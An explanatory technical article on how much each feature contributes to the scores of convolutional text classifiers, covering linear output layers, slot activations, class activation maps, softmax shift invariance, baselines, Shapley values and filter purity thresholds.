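# How much each feature contributes to the score of a deep text classifier, with linear and nonlinear output layers

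## From words to class scores: the parts of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a product review as positive or negative, or a news article as sport or finance. A deep text classifier does this with a neural network of several layers. The network computes a number for each class, called the class score or logit, and outputs the class with the highest score.

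*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes a deep text classifier as having two parts. The first, feature extraction, turns the text into a list of numbers called features. The second, made up of the decision layers, turns the features into class scores. For some decision layers, simple arithmetic gives each feature's contribution to a class score, but for others the contribution is hard to determine.

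A bank that must justify its decisions needs to know what in an applicant's file affected the score. Developers also look for bias, because a classifier trained on flawed data may treat some groups of people worse than others or rely on words that only happened to accompany a class in the training set. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built FIND to help detect and correct such bias. It shows people the phrases that activate each feature and lets them disable features that should not affect the decision.

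### One review, one convolutional layer

The one-layer convolutional neural network (CNN) for text dates from 2014, when Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used it to improve on the best published results in four of seven tasks. It is small enough to follow by hand. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a version with only ten filters on reviews of electronic products and printed what each filter picked out of this review:

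"my … fits perfectly . very well made . nice looking and offers good protection"

The dots stand for a word outside the network's vocabulary. Punctuation marks count as tokens alongside words, so the review has fifteen tokens.

**Embeddings.** The network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in a table. Kim used word2vec vectors of 300 numbers, pretrained on 100 billion words of Google News. In word2vec, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. This can hurt a sentiment classifier as well as help it, because words with opposite sentiments can also have similar vectors. For example, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After training on a sentiment task adjusted the vectors, it was "terrible".

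A classifier could average the embeddings, but it would lose the word order. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), by Yoav Goldberg, gives the example of "it was not good, it was actually quite bad", which has exactly the same average as the sentence with "good" and "bad" swapped. It matters a great deal that "not" comes directly before "good", but it hardly matters where in the review the phrase "not good" appears.

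**Filters and feature maps.** Convolution keeps this local order. A filter is a block of weights that covers an n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. It multiplies every number in the *n* embeddings by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

$$F_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+n-1} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+n-1}$ is the string of embeddings for the n-gram that starts at word *i*. The sum covers each word in turn, so it splits into one score per word. For the n-gram ". very well", one filter in the small network produced 0.98 for the full stop, 2.17 for "very" and 2.63 for "well", a total of 5.78 before any bias.

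The same filter slides along the whole text and produces one value per n-gram. This row of values is the filter's feature map. A fifteen-token text contains thirteen n-grams of three tokens, plus a few more at the edges, where the network pads the text with blank tokens.

**Max-pooling and ReLU.** The network keeps only the largest value from each feature map. It also applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Kim applied the nonlinear function before taking the maximum, while Jacovi and colleagues applied the ReLU after it. With a ReLU the result is the same either way, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. Each filter therefore produces one number, called the pooled feature, however long the text is.

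Seven of the ten filters picked the following n-grams from the review. The last column shows the class for which each feature has its largest weight in the next layer.

| N-gram with the highest value | Score of each token | Sum | Class with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| . very well | 0.98, 2.17, 2.63 | 5.78 | positive |
| perfectly . very | 4.13, 0.45, −0.01 | 4.57 | positive |
| … fits perfectly | −0.06, 2.36, 1.82 | 4.12 | positive |
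| (blank) (blank) my | 0.70, 1.65, 0.16 | 2.51 | positive |
| good protection (blank) | 0.52, 1.60, −0.01 | 2.11 | negative |
| . very well | −0.01, 1.97, −0.55 | 1.41 | negative |
| … fits perfectly | 0.28, 0.61, 0.03 | 0.92 | negative |

Some rows look odd. For example, "good protection" supplies the value for a filter on the negative side, although it isn't a complaint. This happens because each filter always returns its highest value in the review. If the review contains no complaints, a filter that responds to complaints takes that value from a harmless n-gram.

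Pooling can also average values instead of taking the maximum. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), which describes the network that Kim adapted, Ronan Collobert and colleagues reject averaging for one of their tasks, arguing that most words in a sentence have no influence on the label. Goldberg's primer, however, reports that averaging over twenty separate regions worked best for a topic classifier, while a single maximum over the whole text worked best for sentiment. The choice also affects how a feature's value can be traced back to the text. With max-pooling, the value comes from a single n-gram (barring ties), whereas with averaging, every n-gram in the region contributes to it.

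**Class scores and softmax.** The pooled features form a vector $\mathbf{p}$. Kim had 100 filters each for n-grams of three, four and five words, hence 300 pooled features. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw the same network in miniature, with two filters each for two, three and four words, so that six feature maps yield six pooled features and these yield two class scores. The score of class *k* is a weighted sum:

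$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j$$

where $W_{kj}$ is the weight that connects feature *j* to class *k*. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}$$

Two classes with scores of 2 and 0, for example, end up with probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Gradient descent trains the filters and output weights together, and often the embeddings too, adjusting them in small steps to make the correct class more probable. Nobody specifies which phrases a filter responds to, so anyone who wants to know what a feature stands for has to work it out after training.

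### Decision layers with and without hidden units

In the network above, a single linear layer makes up all the decision layers. The alternative is to put one or more hidden layers in between:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \mathbf{s} = W_2 \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

Each hidden unit in $\mathbf{h}$ computes its own weighted sum of all the pooled features and sets it to zero if it is negative. The final layer is still linear, but in the hidden units rather than the features.

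The two layers can compute more than one linear layer only because of the ReLU between them. Without a nonlinear function there, $W_2$ and $W_1$ multiply out to a single matrix. Collobert and colleagues (2011) make this point about their own network, whose nonlinear function is a "hard" hyperbolic tangent that cuts values off at −1 and 1. To label the roles that words play around a verb, they pass 300 pooled features through a hidden layer of 500 units.

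Later, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, passed text character by character through six convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers. In the larger of their two networks, the first two fully connected layers have 2,048 units each, and the third has one unit per class. The network pools over short stretches instead of the whole text, so for an input of 1,014 characters each of its 1,024 final filters still has 34 positions, and the fully connected layers receive 34,816 numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016), by Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang, describes another group's character-level network, which is deeper still, with 29 convolutional layers followed by 4,096 pooled values and two hidden layers of 2,048 units.

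With a single linear layer, each term $W_{kj}\,p_j$ in the score comes from one feature, so we can read that feature's contribution directly. Jacovi and colleagues rely on this to assign each filter a class. They add in a footnote that nonlinear decision layers make it much harder to determine how a given feature affects a given class.

Few people would build a new text classifier with a CNN today, but newer systems are divided in the same way. Most use transformers, networks that repeatedly update each token's vector with information from other tokens. BERT, a transformer that processes the whole text in both directions, places a special token in front of the text and uses that token's final vector to represent the entire input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the decision layer as one linear projection with softmax. A GPT-type model has no such token, and each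 of its vectors draws only on the text up to that point. The clinical classifier in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026) therefore applies a linear layer to the last token's vector. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) uses both a two-layer network with hidden units and a plain linear layer as decision layers on the same frozen language model.

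A linear probe has the same structure. Researchers train a new linear classifier on a language model's internal activations for labelled texts, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses such probes to measure how strongly a text expresses a given concept. The probe learns its own weights for features that come from the language model.

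### From words to a feature, and from a feature to a score

A word affects a class score in two steps that are easy to confuse. First, the words determine a feature's value. To explain this step, we need to identify which n-gram produced the value 5.78 and how much of that value came from "well". The feature then affects the class score, so we also need to know whether 5.78 counts for the positive or the negative class, and by how much.

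The table shows why the two links need separate treatment. The n-gram ". very well" appears twice because it set the value of two features, one favouring the positive class and the other the negative class. The word "very" scored high in both (2.17 and 1.97). Marking "very" as strongly activating would describe the first link accurately but wouldn't show which way the word moved the decision. The last column gives the direction of the second link but not its strength, because it omits the sizes of the weights.

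FIND depends on comparing the phrases associated with a feature to the feature's output weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues show a feature whose n-grams include "love love", "love my" and "loves his". If the output weights connect that feature to the negative class in a sentiment task, the model has a flaw that can't be found from the phrases or the weights alone. If the task is to sort products into categories, the phrases don't help identify any class, whatever the weights are.

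Depth can obscure the link from the text to a feature or the link from a feature to a class score. Both links are short in Kim's network, where each feature comes from one n-gram and has one weight for each class. BERT with a linear output layer also has one weight for each feature and class, but its features come from many layers in which every token mixes with every other. With a hidden layer on top of Kim's pooled features, the n-gram behind each feature is still known, but no single weight connects the feature to a class. The character-level network of Zhang and colleagues has depth in both links. Many modern classifiers have a linear output layer, but this describes only the link from features to class scores.

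### What an explanation is of, and what a contribution is

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish model interpretability, which explains what a trained model has learned in general, from prediction interpretability, which explains how it produced its output for one text. For a filter, a model-level explanation might list the n-grams that score highest across a collection of reviews. One filter in their work reached a score of 7.31 on "poorly designed junk". A prediction-level explanation names the n-gram that the filter picked from a particular review, which may not resemble the highest-scoring ones.

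The bank's customer needs an explanation of one prediction. A developer looking for bias mostly needs an explanation of the model, because correcting individual predictions can add up to a worse classifier overall, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out. In the linear case, an explanation of the model uses weights, which stay the same for every text. An explanation of a prediction uses contributions. A contribution is the part of a text's class score that comes from one feature, so it depends on both the feature's weight and how strongly the text activated the feature.

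A feature's contribution is also measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline, which is commonly all zeros or an average over many texts. Two baselines can give opposite results without either being wrong, because each makes a different comparison. For example, the feature with the value 2.51 in the table, which came from two blanks and the word "my", adds to the positive side against a baseline of zero. But if the same filter averages 3 over all reviews, this review activated the feature less than usual, so against that average it counts against the positive class.

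Finally, features can interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a linear layer adds up the terms of three features, which detect the words "not", "good" and "bad". For "good" to score positive and "not good" negative, the term for "not" must be negative. But for "bad" to score negative and "not bad" positive, the same term must be positive, so no single weight works for both. One solution is to use a filter in the feature extraction that is wide enough to detect "not good" as one n-gram, which allows the output layer to stay linear. Another is to use hidden units in the decision layers that respond to the combination, in which case "not" no longer has one fixed effect on the score.

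## How a linear output layer lets contributions be read exactly

With a linear output layer, the score of class *k* is the bias $b_k$ plus one term $W_{kj}p_j$ for each filter *j*. That term is the filter's exact contribution, because the network computes the score by adding these products, and anyone who has the weights can list them individually. The bias $b_k$ is the same for every text and belongs to no feature. It is the score the class would get if every pooled feature $p_j$ were zero.

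Take a classifier with only two filters, one that responds to "good" and one that responds to "not". For a review that contains "not good", suppose the "good" filter has the value $p_g = 2$ and the "not" filter has the value $p_n = 1$. The classifier computes a single score, which means positive if it is above zero and negative if it is below:

$$s = p_g - 3p_n = 2 - 3 = -1$$

The "good" filter contributes +2 and the "not" filter contributes −3, so the classifier labels the review negative. The "good" filter has the higher value but the smaller contribution, because its weight is a third as large.

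Switching a filter off confirms these numbers. Switching off the "not" filter raises the score by 3, from −1 to 2. If the "good" filter is already off, switching off the "not" filter still raises the score by 3, from −3 to 0. Features don't interact in a linear layer, so the effect of each one is the same whatever the values of the others.

The ReLU also makes the signs easy to read, because it keeps pooled features from being negative, so each contribution has the same sign as its weight. The "not" filter, for example, can lower the score but never raise it. In *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) use a text CNN without this ReLU. They warn that their scores may mislead when all of a filter's values are below zero, and suggest adding a ReLU.

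### From a filter's contribution to single words

Jacovi and colleagues note that, under max-pooling, an n-gram affects the decision only if it scores highest for at least one filter. They also point out that the output layer receives only the filters' values and no information about the words that produced them. Two different n-grams that give a filter the value 4 therefore have the same effect on the class scores.

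An n-gram can also supply the value of several filters, as ". very well" did in the review of the phone case. To find its total effect, Cheng and colleagues keep the values of the filters for which the n-gram scored highest, set the rest to zero and multiply by the output weights. This gives each n-gram a score for every class. The scores of all the n-grams add up to the class score minus its bias, as long as no n-grams tie for a filter's highest value. If a review repeats its highest-scoring phrase word for word, their formula gives both copies the full value, and the sum is too large.

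The n-gram's value also splits exactly, into one number per word, as in the table for the phone case review. Jacovi and colleagues call these numbers slot activations, because a filter for three-word n-grams has a separate block of weights, or slot, for each position. Each one is the inner product (the sum of the products) of a word's embedding and the slot's weights:

$$F = \langle \mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{f}^{(1)} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{w}_2, \mathbf{f}^{(2)} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{w}_3, \mathbf{f}^{(3)} \rangle$$

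For "poorly designed junk", the slot activations in one filter are 5.47 for "poorly", 0.97 for "designed" and 0.87 for "junk", which add up to 7.31. About three quarters of this comes from "poorly". If the filter had a weight of 2 for the negative class, it would contribute 14.62 to that class's score, with 10.94 from "poorly", 1.94 from "designed" and 1.74 from "junk". A word that occurs in several winning n-grams gets a share from each, and Cheng and colleagues add up these shares to score the word.

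A slot activation depends on both the word and its position. In another filter that Jacovi and colleagues examined, "not" has an activation of −2.6 as the first word, −3.4 as the second and −2.49 as the third. This filter has a value of 9.42 for "is surprisingly good", but only 1.7 for "is not good". Here "not" lowers the filter's value before the output layer, whereas in the two-filter example it has its own filter and lowers the score through a negative output weight.

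The slot activations leave out the filter's bias. Jacovi and colleagues ignore the bias when they compare n-grams, since it can't change which n-gram scores highest. But it is still part of the pooled feature, and so of the contribution, even though it doesn't come from any word. We can list it separately or divide it among the words.

Cheng and colleagues divide the bias among the words by giving each word a share of the whole value in proportion to its slot activation. This works badly when the activations nearly cancel. For example, if a two-word n-gram has slot activations of 3.0 and −2.9 and the filter's bias is 0.9, the total value is 1.0. The activations add up to only 0.1, so the proportional rule assigns 30 to one word and −29 to the other. Cheng and colleagues switch to equal shares only when the sum is very close to zero. Listing the bias separately leaves the words at 3.0 and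 −2.9, the values the network computed.

### Average pooling and class activation maps

With average pooling, the contributions still split exactly, but over all positions in the text. Let $F_{ij}$ be the value of filter *j* at position *i*, after the ReLU, in a text with *T* positions. The class score is then

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_i F_{ij} = b_k + \sum_i \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_j W_{kj}F_{ij}\right]$$

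Both versions add up the same products, the first by filter and the second by position, so the expression in square brackets is the contribution of position *i* to class *k*.

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced this rearrangement for image classifiers and called the resulting picture a class activation map. They set the output bias to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy, so the map adds up to the whole class score.

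Suppose the text in the two-filter example has three positions. The "good" filter has the values 3, 0 and 3, which average 2, and the "not" filter has the values 0, 3 and 0, which average 1. The score is still −1, and the three positions contribute +1, −3 and +1. The "good" filter's contribution of +2 is now split between two positions, whereas max-pooling would have assigned it all to one.

Zhou and colleagues expected this difference to affect what the filters learn. Low values outside the best position reduce the feature under averaging but not under max-pooling, so training with averaging should favour filters that respond to every relevant part of the input. They compared the two kinds of pooling in the same image network and found almost equal classification errors (35.0% with averaging and 35.6% with the maximum). Averaging was slightly better at locating the object, with errors on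 56.4% of images against 57.8%. In text, however, the factor $1/T$ makes a single decisive phrase count for less the longer the document is.

In *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2017) applied the method to Kim's text CNN, replacing max-pooling with average pooling. Their filters cover three, four or five words, so each position in the feature map corresponds to an n-gram. To score a word, they average the contributions of all the n-grams that contain it. In "this film is actually quite entertaining", the scores rise steadily from 0.01 for "this" and 0.03 for "film" to 0.22 for "actually", 0.26 for "quite" and 0.35 for "entertaining".

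The n-gram contributions are exact, but averaging them over words assumes that every word in an n-gram contributed equally to activating the filter. "Quite" shares most of its n-grams with "entertaining", so it would score well even if its own slot activations were close to zero. Slot activations would show how much each word contributed, and they are available here too because a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. The word scores of Lee and colleagues also don't add up to the class score, because they leave out the division by the text's length and some of the credit at the edges of the text goes to blank padding.

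With more convolutional layers, each position covers more text. *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) describes a classifier with three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of width five, followed by average pooling and a linear layer with softmax. The last convolutional layer has one position per input word, so a class activation map gives every word a positive or negative contribution to each class. But each of these positions can draw on 13 words. The contribution is exact for the position, but assigning it to the middle word is a simplification. Slot activations cannot correct this, because there are nonlinear layers between the words and the position.

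### The class identity of a filter

The last column of the table for the phone case review gave the class for which each filter has its largest output weight. Jacovi and colleagues call this the filter's class identity:

$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

(The raised 2 after the formula in some copies of the paper is a footnote mark, not an exponent.) They use this label to check whether a high filter value coincides with a prediction of the filter's class, which helps them set a threshold for informative values.

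A filter's class identity correctly shows which of two classes it favours, but can be misleading about the filter's main effect when there are more classes. Suppose a filter in a news classifier has weights of 0.9 for sport, 0.8 for finance and −2.0 for politics. Its class identity is sport, which has the highest weight, but the filter mainly helps to rule out politics and hardly helps to tell sport from finance.

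The largest weight can be negative. A filter with weights of −0.2 for the positive class and −1.5 for the negative class lowers both scores, but its class identity is "positive". This label is right because the filter lowers the negative score more than the positive score.

### Softmax ignores a shift common to all classes

Adding the same number *t* to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The shift multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^t$, which cancels out. Only the differences between class scores matter. For any two classes *a* and *b*,

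$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = s_a - s_b = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_j (W_{aj} - W_{bj})\,p_j$$

The two-filter example used a single score. We can rewrite it as a classifier with one score for each class in any number of ways, as long as the difference between the two scores stays the same. Here are three versions:

| Weights for positive ("good", "not") | Weights for negative ("good", "not") | Scores (positive, negative) | Contribution of "not" to positive | Contribution of "not" to negative |
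|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −3 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 6, 2 | 5, 5 | 14, 15 | +2 | +5 |

All three give this review a 0.27 probability of being positive, and they agree on every other review too. In the last row, the "not" filter raises the positive score by 2 and the negative score by 5, so the difference is −3, as in the other rows. Someone who looked only at the positive score would wrongly conclude that "not" makes the review more likely to be positive.

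Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can add any function of the input, not just a constant, to all the class scores without changing the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to tamper with explanations. It adds the same number, which depends on one corner of a CNN's final pooling layer, to every class score. An explanation of a single class score would then point strongly to that corner, even though the added number doesn't change any prediction.

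There are two common ways to remove the ambiguity. One is to choose a rival class and explain the difference between the two scores. The other, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) recommend in *Not Just A Black Box*, is to subtract the filter's average weight over all classes from each of its weights. A filter with equal weights for all classes then correctly gets a contribution of zero.

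These comparisons can give quite different answers. The news filter's weights of 0.9 for sport, 0.8 for finance and −2.0 for politics have an average of −0.1, and subtracting it gives 1.0, 0.9 and −1.9. The filter therefore counts clearly towards sport when compared with the average class, but its weight for sport is only 0.1 higher than its weight for finance. An explanation needs to make clear whether it answers "Why sport?" or "Why sport and not finance?"

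The class identity of a filter avoids this problem, since a common shift doesn't change which weight is the largest. Cheng and colleagues leave out the output biases because they want to compare features. That is reasonable for ranking n-grams, but the difference $b_a - b_b$ still affects the decision, and a high bias can make the classifier choose a class even when the features slightly favor another.

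Contributions add up only for scores. Their effects on the odds multiply. A contribution of +2 multiplies the odds of the positive class by about 7.4, and a contribution of −3 multiplies them by about 0.05. Together, they change even odds to about 0.37 to 1, or a probability of 0.27.

Dividing the probability itself among the inputs causes problems. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of two inputs that pass through a sigmoid, a function that maps a score to the range from 0 to 1. If only one input is active, with a value of 100, it contributes 0.5 to the output. If both are active at 100, each contributes only 0.25, because one alone already brings the output to its maximum. In both cases, each active input contributes 100 to the score before the sigmoid. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) adds that partial sums of probability contributions can fall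 outside the range from 0 to 1. It suggests the logarithm of the odds as a more natural quantity, but notes that people find contributions to log odds hard to interpret.

### What the baseline changes

The contributions so far used zero as the baseline for every feature. For any other baseline, with feature values $p_j^0$, the difference between the two scores is

$$s_k(\mathbf{p}) - s_k(\mathbf{p}^0) = \sum_j W_{kj}\,(p_j - p_j^0)$$

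The bias cancels because it is part of both scores. Shrikumar and colleagues prove this for any layer that computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The contributions are still exact, and they are complete, meaning they add up to the score minus the baseline's score.

Suppose that over many reviews the "good" filter averages 1 and the "not" filter averages 0.5. With these averages as the baseline, the baseline score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Relative to the baseline, the "good" filter contributes 1 × (2 − 1) = +1 and the "not" filter contributes −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5. The two contributions add up to the change in score from −0.5 to −1.

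A feature can now contribute by being absent. If the "not" filter is at zero in another review, it contributes +1.5, because that review contains less negation than usual. With a baseline of zero, it would contribute nothing.

For max-pooled features, the average is often a more informative baseline than zero. A filter can have a positive value without a real match, as the complaint filter did for "good protection". A baseline of zero counts this background level as a contribution, while subtracting the average removes it. But the average depends on which texts are included. A complaint filter would have a higher average over one-star reviews than over all reviews, and its value for a given text could fall between the two.

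The average baseline also connects linear layers with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. In the example, both features start at their averages, with a score of −0.5. If the value of "good" becomes known first, the score rises by 1 to 0.5, and then "not" lowers it by 1.5 to −1. In the opposite order, "not" lowers it by 1.5 to −2, and then "good" raises it by 1 to −1. The order makes no difference, so there is nothing to average. The Shapley value of feature *j* is simply

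$$\phi_j = W_{kj}\,(p_j - \bar{p}_j)$$

where $\bar{p}_j$ is the feature's mean. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this result for linear models with independent features and credit it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. A proof in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) follows the same steps as the example: whatever set of features is already known, adding feature *j* changes the expected score by the same amount.

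With this formula, the parts of the explanation add up to the score only if the constant part is the model's average output, as in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Lundberg and Lee incorrectly give the constant as the bias. In the example, the bias is 0 and the average output is −0.5.

With several classes, each score has its own set of contributions. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule satisfying the Shapley axioms for several outputs must calculate the contributions to each output from that output alone. To explain the difference between two classes' scores, we can therefore calculate the contributions to each score and subtract.

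Pooled features are rarely independent. Several filters may respond to the same n-gram, and "not" may occur more often in reviews that lack "good". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to handle this dependence. One sets the unknown features to typical values regardless of the known ones, which leaves the formula for $\phi_j$ unchanged. The other uses the known features to predict the unknown ones, which divides credit among features that tend to occur together.

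Their example is the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with every feature at 1 and every mean at 0. If correlations are ignored, the contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.5, the second method changes their contributions to 2.25 and 2.75. It can also assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from four measurements that didn't include body mass index, and the second method still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with those four.

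They argue that whether to divide credit among correlated features depends on the purpose. In a simulated study of gene activity, where the aim was to find the genes that determined a drug response, dividing the credit recovered more of those genes. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by contribution and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking ignored correlations. The weight times the distance from the mean is therefore the right contribution for explaining what a classifier computes, even when the features are correlated.

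## What exact weights still leave out

With a linear output layer, we know exactly how much each filter adds to a class score, but not whether the text contains the pattern the filter is supposed to detect. As the "good protection" example showed, a filter for complaints can contribute to the score of a review that contains no complaints.

Jacovi and colleagues tried to separate the informative values from the rest. They trained one-layer networks on three sets of reviews labelled positive or negative: about 10,000 sentences from movie reviews, 225,000 reviews of electronic products and 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. The networks were small, with 10 or 50 filters, n-grams of two to four words and embeddings of 50 numbers.

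They call an n-gram deliberate if it gave its filter a high value, and accidental if it was selected only because nothing else in the text scored higher. To find the boundary, they ran the classifier over many texts and recorded two things for each filter: its pooled value, and whether the network predicted the class that the filter favours. The purity of a threshold *t* is the share of agreements among the texts that reach it:

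$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{texts with value} \geq t \text{ and a matching prediction}}{\text{texts with value} \geq t}$$

For example, if a positive filter reaches 3 or more in 200 reviews and the network labels 150 of them positive, the filter's purity at a threshold of 3 is 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75 and set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero.

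The procedure removed about 44% of the pooled values in the movie review network, and accuracy rose slightly. The results for electronic products were similar. One filter in the movie review network lost 99.99% of its activations, which effectively deleted it.

The experiment shows that the classifier can choose the right class without those values, but they may still contribute to the scores. Setting a pooled value to zero changes each class score by exactly that feature's contribution. Accuracy can hold steady if the discarded values are nearly the same in every text, or if their contributions cancel out. Purity also measures only how often a filter agrees with the whole network. Jacovi and colleagues note that this agreement weakens as the number of filters grows, so the right purity level depends on the model and the data.

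In the ten-filter network, one positive filter has a value of 2.51 for the phone case review, from two blanks and the word "my". For a review that starts "this product sucked", its value is 2.27, from "product sucked was". The filter therefore adds almost the same amount to the positive score of a happy customer's review and an angry one's. The positive filter that picked ". very well" drops from 5.78 for the first review to 2.77 for the second. Both filters' contributions are exact, but only the second filter helps much to distinguish the reviews.

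### One filter, several patterns

A weight also applies to everything its filter detects, which can be more than one kind of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues took the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot activations, the separate scores of the words in each position. For one filter in the Yelp network, the clustering algorithm found two groups, which contained 83% and 17% of the n-grams:

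| N-gram | Slot activations | Sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01, 3.16, 5.84 | 10.01 | 83% |
| also well worth | 1.83, 3.06, 4.22 | 9.11 | 83% |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97, 4.12, 1.81 | 9.90 | 17% |
| go wrong when | 3.97, 4.12, −0.40 | 7.69 | 17% |

The larger group consists of praise with an intensifying word and relies mostly on the last position. The smaller group relies on the first two. Yelp reviewers mostly use "go wrong" in phrases like "can't go wrong", so it fits in a positive filter.

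The sums are similar, so "was super intriguing" and "go wrong bringing" make almost the same contribution. The filter also covers only three words, so if a customer writes "things go wrong when they're busy", the n-gram "go wrong when" still scores 7.69 and counts in the restaurant's favour. The output weight does not show this problem.

Looking for the words that most activate a filter can be misleading too. The filter that gives "poorly designed junk" 7.31, its top score for a real phrase, would give 10.28 to "poorly displaying landfill", a phrase nobody writes that combines the best word for each position. Across the filters, the best real n-grams score about 30% below the best possible ones. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word can score high in a position where it hardly ever occurs beside other high-scoring words, because such a score has no consequences in training. They suggest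 that someone could fool the classifier by inserting nonsense phrases, but they didn't test this.

Some filters also suppress phrases. To find these cases, Jacovi and colleagues searched for low-scoring n-grams that differed from high-scoring ones by a single word. One filter scores "is not good" far below "is surprisingly good" and reacts similarly to "only", with an activation of −2.82 in "is only useful". Jacovi and colleagues distinguish these cases from phrases like "is extremely limited", which score low largely because they lack a strong word such as "useful".

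Suppression is easy to miss in a list of contributions. A suppressed n-gram often loses to another n-gram in the text, which then gets credit for the filter's whole value. The explanation might list a harmless phrase with a small contribution but omit the reason it is small, a "not" in front of "good".

It is unclear how much accuracy depends on these position effects. In *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, Marzban and Crick (2021) trained a network with two convolutional layers on IMDb movie reviews. They then shuffled the positions within each first-layer filter, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Test accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.4%, compared with 67.9% when the first layer had random weights. However, the later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters. Marzban and Crick had also removed common words using the NLTK toolkit, whose standard list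 includes "not", so their network may have had little negation to detect.

### Deleting the winning phrase

People often read a contribution as a prediction of what would happen if a phrase weren't there. Under max-pooling, this can be badly wrong.

Take the two-filter classifier again, with the score $s = p_g - 3p_n$. The "good" filter has the value 2 and the "not" filter has the value 1, so the score is −1. Suppose that the value of 2 comes from one n-gram, and that a second n-gram elsewhere in the review gives the "good" filter a value of 1.8. If we delete the winning phrase, the runner-up replaces it:

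| Change | "Good" filter | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | |
| Delete the winning phrase | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Delete the runner-up | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Delete both phrases | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Switch off the filter | 0 | −3 | 2 |

(This assumes that the deletions don't affect the "not" filter and that no third n-gram activates the "good" filter.)

The winning phrase has a contribution of +2, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2. In general, if $p^{(1)}$ is the filter's highest value and $p^{(2)}$ is the highest value after the deletion, then

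$$\text{contribution} = W p^{(1)}, \qquad \text{effect of deletion} = W\,(p^{(1)} - p^{(2)})$$

The two are equal only if nothing else in the text activates the filter. Deleting a phrase also breaks up the n-grams that overlap with it and creates new ones where its neighbours meet. If the phrase supplied the value of several filters, as ". very well" did, all those values change at once.

The two phrases interact. Deleting the winner alone changes the score by 0.2 and deleting the runner-up alone changes nothing, but deleting both changes the score by 2. A linear output layer rules out interactions between filters, but taking the maximum within each filter creates them between phrases. The Shapley value, which averages each phrase's effect over both orders in which the phrases could be added, assigns 1.1 to the winner and 0.9 to the runner-up, whereas their exact contributions are 2 and 0.

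All of these numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on what we want to know. The contribution identifies the phrase whose value the network used. A writer who wants to change the classifier's decision by editing the text needs to know how much deleting a phrase changes the score, and that change may be close to zero for any one phrase.

Reviews are often repetitive, so this isn't a rare case. Their vocabulary is also redundant. Marzban and Crick ranked words by how strongly they activated the first-layer filters and trained a new network on only the top 5%, or 1,169 of 23,363 words. It reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the full vocabulary. But the new network could learn to rely on the remaining words, so this is weak evidence of which words the original network used.

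### Asking people to read the filters

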